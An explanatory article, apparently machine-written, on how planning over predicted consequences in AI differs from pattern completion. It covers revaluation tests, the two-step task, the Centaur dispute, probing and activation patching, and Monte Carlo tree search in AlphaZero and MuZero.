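# Foresight and Planning in AI Systems: How Choosing by Predicted Consequences Differs from Producing Plausible Answers

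## What does it mean to choose an action by its predicted consequences?

In artificial intelligence, foresight is the ability to predict how an agent's action would change the world. Planning is choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences. Chess programs have worked this way for decades, and so do route finders and many robots. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead learn to continue text. With enough text, they become fluent, meaning they can produce output that reads as a plausible answer. A fluent system may write a sensible plan without predicting any of its consequences.

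Choosing an action by its predicted consequences means predicting what each option would cause in the situation at hand and comparing the results. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026), which tests whether AI agents use a simulator when they have one, gives the example of a household robot told to get smoke out of a kitchen. A plausible answer is to open the window, wait for the air to clear, and close the window. But wind from the open window can blow loose papers into a spill, leaving the robot with a contaminated floor to deal with as well as the smoke. To choose by predicted consequences, the robot would predict what the wind would do to the papers before opening the window, and compare that outcome with the results of moving the papers first or switching on the extractor fan.

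On a still day, both methods might give the same plan for clearing smoke from a kitchen, word for word, but they would reach it differently. Pattern completion means producing the output that best fits regularities in the training data, without comparing consequences. It is often good enough, because people have cleared smoke from many kitchens and written about it.

### The parts of a decision

The exact vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where everything is and how it is moving. An agent can rarely observe the full state, but the definitions are simpler if we assume it can. An action is anything the agent can do in a state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. A reward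 is a number assigned to what happens, and it defines what counts as doing well. Together, these make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the agent can ignore how it reached the present state.

A policy is a rule, often a trained network, that maps a situation directly to an action or to a probability for each action. A world model is any part of a system that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Qian and colleagues describe the real environment and the world model as two functions that each take a state and an action and return a next state. Calling the world model, however, does not change the real world.

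The term "world model" is also used more loosely than in this definition. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) describes it as overloaded, since it is applied to video generators, physics engines and robot controllers. A world model used for planning has to take the action as an input. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a model trained on video alone, with no record of who did what, averages over whatever actions the people in the footage took. Such a model may predict well what usually comes next in a smoky kitchen, but it gives no separate predictions for opening the window and turning on the fan.

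With a world model and a reward in hand, the planner's rule is short: choose the action with the highest expected sum of later rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a case of the principle of maximum expected utility, and writes the sum with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to reach the reward sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is myopic. For a task of known, fixed length, γ can be 1.

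### Two doors

An agent choosing between two doors illustrates the rule. Door A opens on corridor A, which leads to a red room 8 times in 10 and otherwise to an empty one. Door B opens on corridor B, which always leads to a blue room. The agent receives a reward of 10 in the red room, 6 in the blue room, and nothing in the empty room or the corridors.

A planner works backwards from the rooms, with γ = 1:

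- Corridor A is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.
- Corridor B is worth 1 × 6 = 6.

Each door always leads to its own corridor, so door A is worth 8 and door B is worth 6, and the planner opens A. A myopic agent has no reason to prefer either door, because neither gives an immediate reward.

The planner's choice depends on its transition probabilities, but they do not need to be exact. Door A is the better choice whenever the chance of red is above 0.6. A planner that estimates 0.65 has a poor world model but still opens the right door, while one that estimates 0.55 compares 5.5 with 6 and opens the wrong one. Zhu likewise observes that a world model's predictive accuracy can differ from its usefulness for decisions, and that errors matter most in the situations the agent's own choices lead to.

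An agent with no world model could keep one number for each door, starting at zero. After each visit, it moves that door's number a tenth of the way towards the reward from that visit. A first red room raises door A's number from 0 to 1, a second raises it to 1.9, and an empty room lowers it to 1.71. After many visits, A's number fluctuates around 8 and B's settles at 6. The agent then opens the door with the higher number.

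This is model-free learning, which means choosing from values or habits stored from past experience. The planner's method is model-based. The model-free agent ends up with the same two numbers as the planner and opens the same door, but it has stored nothing about corridors, colours or the odds of an empty room. An even simpler version would store only a policy, "open A", without the numbers.

The learner also has to open a door to learn what it is worth. If its first try at door A leads to the empty room, which happens one time in five, and it then tries door B, its estimates are 0 for A and 0.6 for B. An agent that always opens the door with the higher estimate would never go back to A. Model-free learners therefore need some deliberate exploration, such as an occasional random choice.

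Psychologists make the same distinction in people. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes the model-based system as slow and computationally demanding but able to find good actions from states it has never encountered, and the model-free system as fast but dependent on earlier experience. Model-based planning is demanding because K options at each of N steps give Kᴺ sequences to consider. Ten choices between two doors give 1,024 sequences, and twenty give more than a million. Search algorithms exist because practical planners cannot consider every sequence.

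Someone watching the agents from outside can tell which one is the planner only if the doors or rooms change.

### What next-token prediction rewards

Language models first learn to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, calls the result a base model, meaning a network that has read a very large amount of text, has learned only to predict the next token, and is more likely to continue a question than answer it. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training tries to lower the loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) puts this process at the centre of modern AI and describes most other methods as "harnessing" the intelligence it produces.

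Suppose a large collection of diaries describes visits to the two doors, and seven in ten of the writers were cautious and opened door B. After the words "I opened door", the network gets its lowest average loss, about 0.61 using natural logarithms, by giving B a probability of 0.7 and A a probability of 0.3. A network that put 99% on door A, which pays better, would have an average loss of about 3.23. The payouts don't affect the loss, which depends on how well the network's probabilities match what the writers did, whether or not they chose well.

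The diaries also record what happened after people chose a door. Some of them read "I opened door A, walked down the corridor and came into a room that was", and here the model minimizes its loss by giving "red" a probability of 0.8, which is the transition probability itself. Training on the same text has therefore produced a piece of a policy (what people do at the doors) and a piece of a world model (what happens when they do it). Zhu shows that this holds generally. When a history of observations and actions is written out as one long sequence, next-token prediction trains both parts at once, in a single network.

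So foresight can emerge as a by-product of pretraining. Zhu cautions that plausible continuations do not guarantee accurate predictions about the effects of actions, especially for unfamiliar actions or over many steps. A second gap is probably more important for planning. Nothing in the loss connects the network's predictions about outcomes to its choice of action. A network can assign a probability of 0.8 to "red" after door A, and so have enough information to work out that A is worth more, yet still write "door B" seven times in ten.

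Later training changes the objective. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the base model on example answers, then train it on people's preferences between pairs of its own answers. Then comes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome: whether the mathematical answer matches, or whether the code passes its tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average of

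r − β × (drift from the reference model)

where r is 1 for an answer that passes the check and 0 for one that fails. Drift is a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had before this stage, and β sets how much that movement costs.

If the diary-trained network is trained this way, with a checker that gives a reward of 1 for "door A" and 0 for "door B", the best policy under the objective multiplies the starting probability of A by e^(1/β), then rescales both probabilities to sum to 1. With β at 0.5, door A rises from 30% to about 76%. With β at 0.1, it rises to more than 99.9%. The starting probabilities still matter, because multiplication can't raise a probability of zero. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) states that next-token prediction supplies the initial policy from which reinforcement learning proceeds.

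In the formal set-up, each token is an action, the state is the text so far, and the transition adds the token to the end. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) notes that in reasoning tasks these transitions are deterministic and the only reward comes at the final outcome. A world model of this process is trivial, because writing "window" predictably makes the text one word longer. The consequences that are hard to predict, such as wind blowing papers around, happen in the world the text describes.

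Training on outcomes, then, makes a model's output depend on what that output leads to, but it does not determine how the model arrives at the output. The reward is the same whether a network that has learned to write "door A" has stored the answer, as the model-free agent stored its number, or calculates something about corridors and rooms each time.

Written reasoning adds another place where the calculation could happen. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace might state that A gives red with probability 0.8 and so is worth 8, that B is worth 6, and that A is therefore better. Taken at face value, this is planning. But training rewards the whole sequence according to its final answer, so it strengthens whatever kinds of working tended to come before correct answers, whether or not the answers depended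 on them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that reasoning traces, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time were all introduced over the same few months, which makes it hard to credit any one of them with what the newer models can do.

We therefore cannot tell what kind of system a language model is from its pretraining alone. "It only predicts the next word" accurately describes the first training objective, but gives little information about the computation a finished model carries out before each word. For the same reason, training a model on outcomes does not show that it plans.

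### Prediction, goals, comparison and feedback

The idea that thinking works by prediction is older than these systems. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives, conclude which is best and react to situations before they arise. These abilities can exist separately, and much confusion about AI comes from finding one of them in a system and assuming the others.

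A system can predict without having a goal. One of Craik's examples is Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations of different frequencies to give the water level at a port. It predicts very well but has no preference for one tide over another. Much the same is true of a language model completing the door diaries.

An agent can also have a goal without foresight. The model-free agent at the doors was shaped entirely by reward, and it reliably chooses the door with the money. It stores an expected payout for each door, which is a kind of prediction, but it has no representation of what is behind either door.

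Comparing alternatives counts as planning only when the system compares their predicted outcomes, which here are the predicted states of the kitchen. A language model could instead write five plans for clearing the smoke and keep the one it rates as the most probable text. It would probably choose the window every time, because that is what people usually write.

Correcting a mistake after feedback is the ability most easily confused with foresight. A robot that opens the window, detects the papers blowing around and shuts it again has behaved sensibly, but it learned what would happen only after it acted. Craik illustrates the difference with a bridge. Engineers can calculate beforehand whether it will bear a train, or they can build it haphazardly and wait to see whether it collapses. Both methods yield the same information, but calculation lets the engineers discover a weakness without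 losing the bridge.

Feedback can also mislead. A visitor to the two doors might start at A, stay with any door that leads to a reward, and switch after finding an empty room. A eventually leads to the empty room, so the visitor switches to B. Because B always leads to a reward, the visitor never returns to A and earns 6 a visit, while the planner averages 8.

Good controllers use both prediction and feedback. In model predictive control, a standard engineering method, the system plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes the result, and then plans again. Feedback corrects the world model's errors before they build up, but it comes too late when a wrong action can't be undone. Qian and colleagues give the example of an agent trapped in a room, which can either try to break down a reinforced metal door or crawl into a narrow air vent, with no way back from either. The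 agent runs both actions through a world model before it moves. In the simulation, the door holds and the vent leads out.

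## How can a test tell planning from pattern completion?

The planner and the model-free learner at the two doors both open door A. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing something behind the doors and watching which door each opens next. Psychologists call this a revaluation test.

Suppose the experimenter puts the agent straight into the red room, bypassing the doors, and the agent finds that the room now pays 5 instead of 10. The planner uses the new reward in its calculation, gets 0.8 × 5 = 4 for door A, and opens door B, which is worth 6. The model-free learner has also seen the new reward, but its stored numbers belong to the doors. A still has 8, so it opens A again. With a learning rate of 0.1, its number for A after n more tries is on average

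4 + 4 × 0.9ⁿ

This value first falls below 6 at n = 7, so the learner needs about seven more tries of A to make the choice the planner made immediately.

The first choice after the change best tells the two agents apart, because by the tenth visit both will probably be opening door B. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, stress that the agents differ in kind and not in learning speed. A faster learner would need fewer tries, but it would still have to go through door A before its number for A could change.

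*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with levers that animal researchers have long used. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for another flavour. The experimenter then makes one flavour unpleasant by pairing it with illness away from the levers. When the animal returns to the levers, the food supply is off, so it can't learn anything new by pressing them. An animal that represents what each lever delivers will avoid the one for the flavour that was paired with illness. Animals often pass this test early in training and can fail it after long practice, so the result shows how the animal is choosing at that point, not what it is capable of.

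### A learner that passes half the test

Another test restores the red room's reward to 10 and swaps where the corridors lead. Corridor A now goes to the blue room, and corridor B goes to the red room 8 times in 10 and otherwise to the empty one. The agent learns this by starting in each corridor several times, again without touching the doors. A planner combines the facts that door B opens on corridor B and that corridor B usually leads to the red room. It calculates that door B is now worth 8 and door A only 6, so it switches to door B. The model-free learner keeps opening door A.

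One well-known method of learning handles the change of reward and fails the change of route. The successor representation stores, for each state, how often every other state follows it. Formally, M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to state s′ after starting from s, discounted by γ. The value of a state is then a single weighted sum:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward in s′. At the two doors, with γ = 1, the stored entries for door A are 0.8 for red and 0.2 for empty, and door B has 1 for blue. When the red room's reward falls to 5, the sum for A becomes 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the agent switches to B as promptly as the planner.

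The agent fails when the corridors are swapped because each step updates only the entries for the state it has just left, moving them towards the entries for the state it has reached. When it starts in the corridors, it corrects their entries but not the doors', so it still computes 8 for A and 6 for B and opens the wrong door. Russek and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes. An agent using the successor representation found the shortest path to a newly placed reward, but it headed towards a new barrier that it had encountered only from nearby, and no choice of settings fixed this.

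This makes it an intermediate case. The agent predicts where each door leads and compares the doors by what it expects to find there. But each prediction summarises a whole journey, and the agent can't replace a single step within it. The summary also assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did while learning. If corridor A had a side room that the agent always walked past, the entry for that room would be zero, and a large reward placed there would add nothing to the value of door A.

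People may rely on similar shortcuts. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a human version of the test in which participants see two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a reward. They then see only the later parts, with either the rewards or the final stimuli swapped, and choose between the two starting points. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Momennejad and colleagues showed that people have difficulty with changed transitions, as a successor representation predicts.

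But a learner that stores values can pass both tests without planning when it chooses, if it has idle time to replay remembered steps. It might replay "door B, corridor B" and then "corridor B, red room", updating its values as if it had made the trip. With enough replay, its values match the planner's before it sees the doors again. Russek and colleagues note that replay fails when time is short or the situation is truly new, so experimenters can better detect planning at the moment of choice by testing immediately.

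### The two-step task

A revaluation test yields very few informative choices per subject. To collect more, *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) built a small revaluation into every round of a game. A player first chooses between two options. Each leads to its own second stage 70% of the time and to the other option's second stage 30% of the time. In the second stage, the player chooses between two more options, each with its own chance of a reward. Those chances drift slowly, so the player always has something to learn, while the 70/30 split stays fixed.

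Later versions dress this up as space travel. Ship X usually flies to planet X and ship Y to planet Y, and aliens on each planet hand over treasure or junk. Suppose every alien starts with an estimated value of 0.5. The player takes ship X, lands on planet Y by the rare route, and finds treasure. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of that alien, and so of planet Y, rises to 0.6. A planner now compares

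- ship X: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- ship Y: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

and switches to ship Y, even though it has just won with ship X. A simple model-free learner raises its number for ship X to 0.6 and takes ship X again. The two strategies therefore differ after rare flights:

| Last round | Model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | repeat the ship | repeat the ship |
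| Rare planet, treasure | repeat the ship | switch |
| Usual planet, junk | switch | switch |
| Rare planet, junk | switch | repeat the ship |

Daw and colleagues had 17 people play 201 rounds each, and as a group they showed both patterns. A reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as the model-free account predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based, though individuals varied a lot. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, where many researchers had expected a purely model-free signal. Daw and colleagues took this as a challenge to the idea that the brain has a separate model-free learner.

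Language models can play the game in text. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) ran 200 games of 20 rounds each with GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. GPT-3 became less likely to choose the same ship again after finding treasure by the rare route, and more likely to after finding junk that way. Binz and Schulz read this as a sign of model-based learning. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave the task to 35 language models as one of seven psychology experiments. Models with more parameters were more model-based, and GPT-4 scored well above the average person. Neither the amount of training data nor training on code made a clear difference.

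### Habits that look like plans

An earlier result from a small network is a reason for caution. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from step to step, on a variant of the two-step task with a 75/25 split. In each episode, one second-stage state, chosen at random, gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The researchers then froze the weights, so the network could adapt to a new episode only through its changing activity. Its choices showed a perfectly model-based profile.

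Perhaps the network had learned to plan. Wang and colleagues suspected something simpler, which Akam and colleagues had described the year before. In the language of the space game, it is a rule with four parts:

- after treasure on planet X, take ship X
- after treasure on planet Y, take ship Y
- after junk on planet X, take ship Y
- after junk on planet Y, take ship X

An agent with this rule switches ships after a rare flight to treasure, just as a planner does, but without predicting where either ship will go. Ordinary model-free learning can find the rule if the agent treats "treasure on planet X last time" as a situation with its own stored values. Akam and colleagues also simulated a more refined agent that keeps a running estimate of which planet is currently rich and has a fixed habit for each case. On a simplified version of the task, it earned as much as the planner. Its choices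 looked very similar to the planner's even when the analysis covered many past rounds, and only a detailed statistical fit distinguished the two.

The imitation is a particular worry for GPT-3 because each ship in the text version is named after its usual destination. A system that simply continues towards the planet where treasure last appeared will therefore produce much of the model-based signature. Binz and Schulz's result is compatible with both planning and this simpler strategy.

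The original task also gives players little reason to plan. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the best planner found a reward in 55.7% of rounds and the best simple model-free learner in 55.8%. The planner did better in their simplified version, 64.9% against 59.4%, but that version introduced a misleading correlation. A learner that strongly prefers the correct option is likely both to repeat its choice and to reach a reward by the common route. The standard analysis can mistake this correlation for planning unless it includes a separate term for the tendency to repeat correct choices.

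A better fix is to combine the game with the swapped corridors. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* introduces a version in which the common and rare transitions occasionally trade places. The rule "after treasure on planet X, take ship X" is then right in some periods and wrong in others. Fixed habits therefore stop working, while a planner only has to update its transition probabilities. I expect even this version to give somewhat weaker evidence of planning when a network trains through thousands of reversals, because it could learn a separate set of habits for each period.

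### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Its developers presented it in 2025 as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and the two-step task was among their main evidence. Centaur predicted people's choices well even when the task used magic carpets instead of spaceships. When it played by itself, it reproduced the human spread from mostly model-free to mostly model-based play.

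Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that matching human output does not show that a system computes as humans do. They score each system by its average loss, −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scores 0.51, a standard mixture of model-based and model-free learning 0.61, and Llama without Centaur's fine-tuning 0.63. The researchers also gave five general-purpose language models a file of information about the task, and these scored between 0.54 and 0.58 without fine-tuning.

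That comparison is weaker than it looks because much of the fit depended on the current round's reward information, which the file supplied. When the researchers removed it, the scores of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to guessing. They also estimated probabilities by counting repeated answers, whereas Centaur's score comes directly from its token probabilities, and they advise against treating the figures as directly comparable.

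But their objection doesn't depend on the comparison. Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, which are partly model-based. Any system that predicts those choices well will reproduce the model-based pattern, just as a network trained on the door diaries reproduces the writers' caution. Pirolli (2025) similarly argues in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

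Da Pelo and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they conclude that Centaur has no mechanism for model-based evaluation. They point out that it produces each answer in a single pass through the network, with no explicit table of transition probabilities. But training could have stored those probabilities in the weights, and choice data can't rule this out.

Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than playing well alone, because the person's earlier choices are in the prompt. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on a card-sorting game from outside its training data, in which the correct rule changes without warning. Centaur kept using the old rule after a change far more often than people do, which is the kind of failure that revaluation tests are designed to detect.

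### Changed names and unfamiliar problems

With language models, an experimenter rarely knows which problems were in the training data. One remedy is obfuscation, which replaces the meaningful names in a problem with random strings but keeps its structure. The two doors might become "vrk" and "ople", and the red room "tizz". The probabilities and rewards stay the same, so the calculation does too, but a system that relies on familiar associations between words can no longer use them.

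If performance collapses when random strings replace the names, the system was relying on the names. It may still be able to plan, since random strings are harder to keep track of and a planner may reasonably use its knowledge of what doors and corridors are like. If performance holds up, the system didn't need the names, but it may have learned a routine for problems with that structure. Centaur's success with magic carpets is ambiguous in this way, because the new story kept the structure of the old 70/30 task. A convincing test therefore changes the structure as well, ideally by using a program to generate new problems. Researchers have applied obfuscation most prominently to classic planning puzzles, where it sharply lowered the scores of earlier language models.

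The reverse manipulation keeps the familiar words and changes the problem. Binz and Schulz did this with well-known puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, which tempts people to answer that the ball costs 10 cents. They changed the text to say that the bat cost $1.00 more than *the bat*, which is impossible, and GPT-3 still answered 10 cents. In a card puzzle, GPT-3 picked the right cards, A and 7, when they appeared in the usual order, but switched to A and K when the researchers reordered them. An answer is good evidence of pattern completion on a problem if it stays the same when the problem changes, or changes when only the presentation does. These results are about GPT-3, and newer models need their own tests.

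### Extra thinking time

Search takes computation, whereas a stored policy produces an answer immediately. If a system chooses better given more time, it is probably doing useful computation when it chooses. The evidence for planning is more specific if the gain grows with the number of steps the system must look ahead. Extra time should help a planner little at the two doors and a lot in a maze with ten junctions.

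But thinking time can help for reasons other than search. A language model may use the extra text to restate the problem, recall a relevant fact or check its arithmetic. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt on five models. Asking the models to break the problem into steps raised their average model-basedness on the two-step task by about 65%, while asking them to step back and identify the key concepts first raised it by about 119%. The researchers suggest that stepping back may help a model represent the structure of the problem, which is a different benefit from comparing more possible futures.

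If a system gains nothing from more time, the result is also ambiguous. The system may be unable to plan, it may have planned during training and stored the results (amortised planning), or it may complete a short search inside a single pass through the network.

When a model's reasoning is written out, an experimenter can edit it. Suppose the written reasoning gives door A a value of 8 and door B a value of 6. The experimenter changes the 8 to a 4 and lets the model continue. If it now chooses B, the written comparison influenced the choice. If it still chooses A, either it detected the error or the choice didn't depend on that line. Further edits can help distinguish between these explanations.

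### What a probe can read

Latent planning happens inside a network's activations and leaves no text to edit, so researchers look for it with probes. They run the network on many problems, record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers h, and label each record with a fact such as which room the agent later enters. They then train a simple classifier, the probe, on some of the records to predict the label from h. A typical probe calculates w·h + b, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and predicts "red room" when the result is above zero. If the probe does well on records it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the future room.

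That information may be there even if the agent doesn't plan. An agent with only a policy might open door A on some visits and door B on others. Its activations must differ between the two, or it couldn't act differently. A probe can learn from its training data that the activations before opening A usually precede the red room, and those before opening B the blue room. It will then predict the agent's future quite accurately, although the agent represents only its next action.

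Experimenters can reduce this problem by changing the corridors between episodes and showing the agent a map, so that the door alone no longer predicts the room. They can also train the same probe on the raw input, or on a network with random weights, to measure how much of the answer it can recover without the trained network's computation. If the probe does better on the trained network, that network has probably computed something about where the doors lead.

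Even when a probe finds information in a network, the network's choice may not depend on it, just as the diary-trained network's choice of door didn't have to depend on its odds for the red room. A probe also can't show that information is absent, since the network may hold it in a form that a simple classifier misses. Centaur's developers used a related method when they predicted people's brain activity from the model's activations, and Da Pelo and colleagues similarly object that such a match is only a correlation.

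### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses a predicted future, researchers have to change the prediction and see whether the choice changes. A common method, activation patching, needs two inputs that lead to different outputs. In the first run, the red room's reward is 10 and the network chooses door A, while in the second run the reward is 5 and it chooses door B. The researcher saves the activations from the first run, then repeats the second run but replaces the activations at one location with the saved ones. The rest of the network then computes its output as usual.

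We can measure the patch's effect by how much of the difference between the two runs it restores. Suppose the network's score for A minus its score for B is +2 in the first run and −2 in the second, and the patch brings the second run up to +1. The patch has then restored (1 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 75% of the difference. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the information that separates the two runs affects the output.

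This map does not yet identify planning. A location near the end of the network may hold only the finished decision, "open A", and patching it would change the output just as effectively. The experiment has to separate a predicted consequence from a decision, and a careful choice of runs can do that:

- In the run that supplies the activations, the map shows the corridors swapped and the red room pays 10. Door A is worth 6 and door B is worth 8, so the network chooses B.
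- In the run that receives them, the corridors are in their original places and the red room pays 5. Door A is worth 4 and door B is worth 6, so the network again chooses B.

If the patched location holds the decision, the network will keep choosing B. If it holds the predicted destinations, the network will combine the swapped corridors with a reward of 5 in the red room. Door A is then worth 6 and door B is worth 4, so the network should choose A, which it didn't do in either original run. This would be strong evidence that the network compares predicted consequences, because a stored decision could not have produced the new choice.

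Researchers have used patching to test for look-ahead in game-playing and other networks, but the method has weaknesses. Activations from one run can be out of distribution in another, which alone may make the network behave oddly, so researchers also patch in unrelated activations as a control. A patch with no effect is hard to interpret because another part of the network may carry the same information. A positive result applies only to the kinds of problem tested. For example, a network that compares destinations on a map with two doors may rely on learned patterns instead when the building is larger.

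## What does search over a world model add to a trained network?

In game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, the planner is a separate piece of software that calls a trained network, so researchers can switch off the planner and measure how much worse the program plays. Planning that happens inside a network's activations is harder to study because it is hard to find and remove.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), learns chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It starts with the rules of each game but no human games to learn from. Its network takes a position and returns a policy, which is a probability for each move (called the prior), and a value, which ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The world model is the rules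 of the game, which give the exact position that follows any move.

### Monte Carlo tree search

A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so there are about 810,000 ways to play the next four. Monte Carlo tree search examines a small, promising part of these possibilities. It builds a tree with positions as nodes and moves as branches, and each simulation adds one position in four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest score, and repeat until the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
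2. Expansion: add that position to the tree, along with the network's prior for each of its moves.
3. Evaluation: take the network's value for the new position.
4. Backup: pass the value back along the path. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its average value is updated. The sign flips at each level, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

The "Monte Carlo" in Monte Carlo tree search refers to chance. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains that earlier tree searches evaluated a new position by playing random moves from it, while the newer programs use a learned value.

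The score used in selection is

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is its prior and N is its number of visits. The total is the number of visits to all moves from the same position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2026) gives this formula for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design. In Leela, c grows slowly as visits accumulate.

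Suppose a player can either capture a pawn or retreat a bishop, and the network gives these moves priors of 0.8 and 0.2. Let c be 1, let Q be 0 for an untried move, and let ties go to the move with the higher prior. All values below are from this player's point of view.

| Simulation | Score of capture | Score of retreat | Move followed | Value found | Move's new average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
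| 1 | 0 | 0 | capture | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | capture | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.28 | retreat | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.47 | retreat | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | retreat | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The first simulation values the capture at 0.4. The second goes one move further and finds a reply that traps the capturing piece, which lowers the capture's average to (0.4 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.2. In the third simulation, the capture scores −0.2 + 0.8 × √2 / 3 = 0.18, less than the retreat's score, so the search tries the retreat. After five simulations, the retreat has three visits and the capture has two. In match play, AlphaZero chooses the move with the most visits, so here it would retreat, while the network alone would have captured the pawn.

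The capture's average of −0.2 is still too high if the opponent's best reply makes the capture worth −0.8. Further simulations would mostly follow that reply and pull the average down. Conventional chess engines instead use alpha-beta search, which assumes the best move for each side at every level. Silver and colleagues argue that alpha-beta search carries a network's largest errors to the top of the tree, while averaging tends to cancel them out. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, examined 70 million. In their 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

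### A world model without the rules

Nobody can hand a household robot the complete rules of a kitchen. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, learns a substitute for the rules from experience. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

- The representation function turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
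- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search works much as before, except that the dynamics function produces each new node. MuZero rules out illegal moves only in the current position. Deeper in the tree, it could consider an illegal move or continue past checkmate, but it soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games.

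MuZero trains on stretches of recorded play. The model receives the observations at the start of a stretch and the next five actions. At each step, its predicted reward should match the reward the agent received, and its predicted policy should match the share of visits that the search gave each action. In board games, the predicted value should match the final result. In Atari video games, where play can last much longer, it should match the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. Training adjusts all three of the model's functions together to reduce the errors.

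MuZero's training does not compare its hidden states with the real next board or screen. In the two-door example, the hidden state for corridor A could omit the colour of the rooms, as long as the model still predicted the right rewards and values. The model therefore doesn't have to predict irrelevant detail, but it is probably also less useful for a new goal, because training does not preserve information that matters only to other goals.

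MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games. It also outscored R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent, on 42 of 57 Atari games.

### Switching off the search

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, played only Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports a tournament that included both the full program and its network without search. The network alone, which always played the move it gave the highest probability, earned an Elo rating of 3,055. The full program, with five seconds of search per move, earned 5,185.

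On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning. Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000. The raw network was still a strong player, rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made a similar comparison in chess, using 400 simulations per move:

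| Elo rating | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

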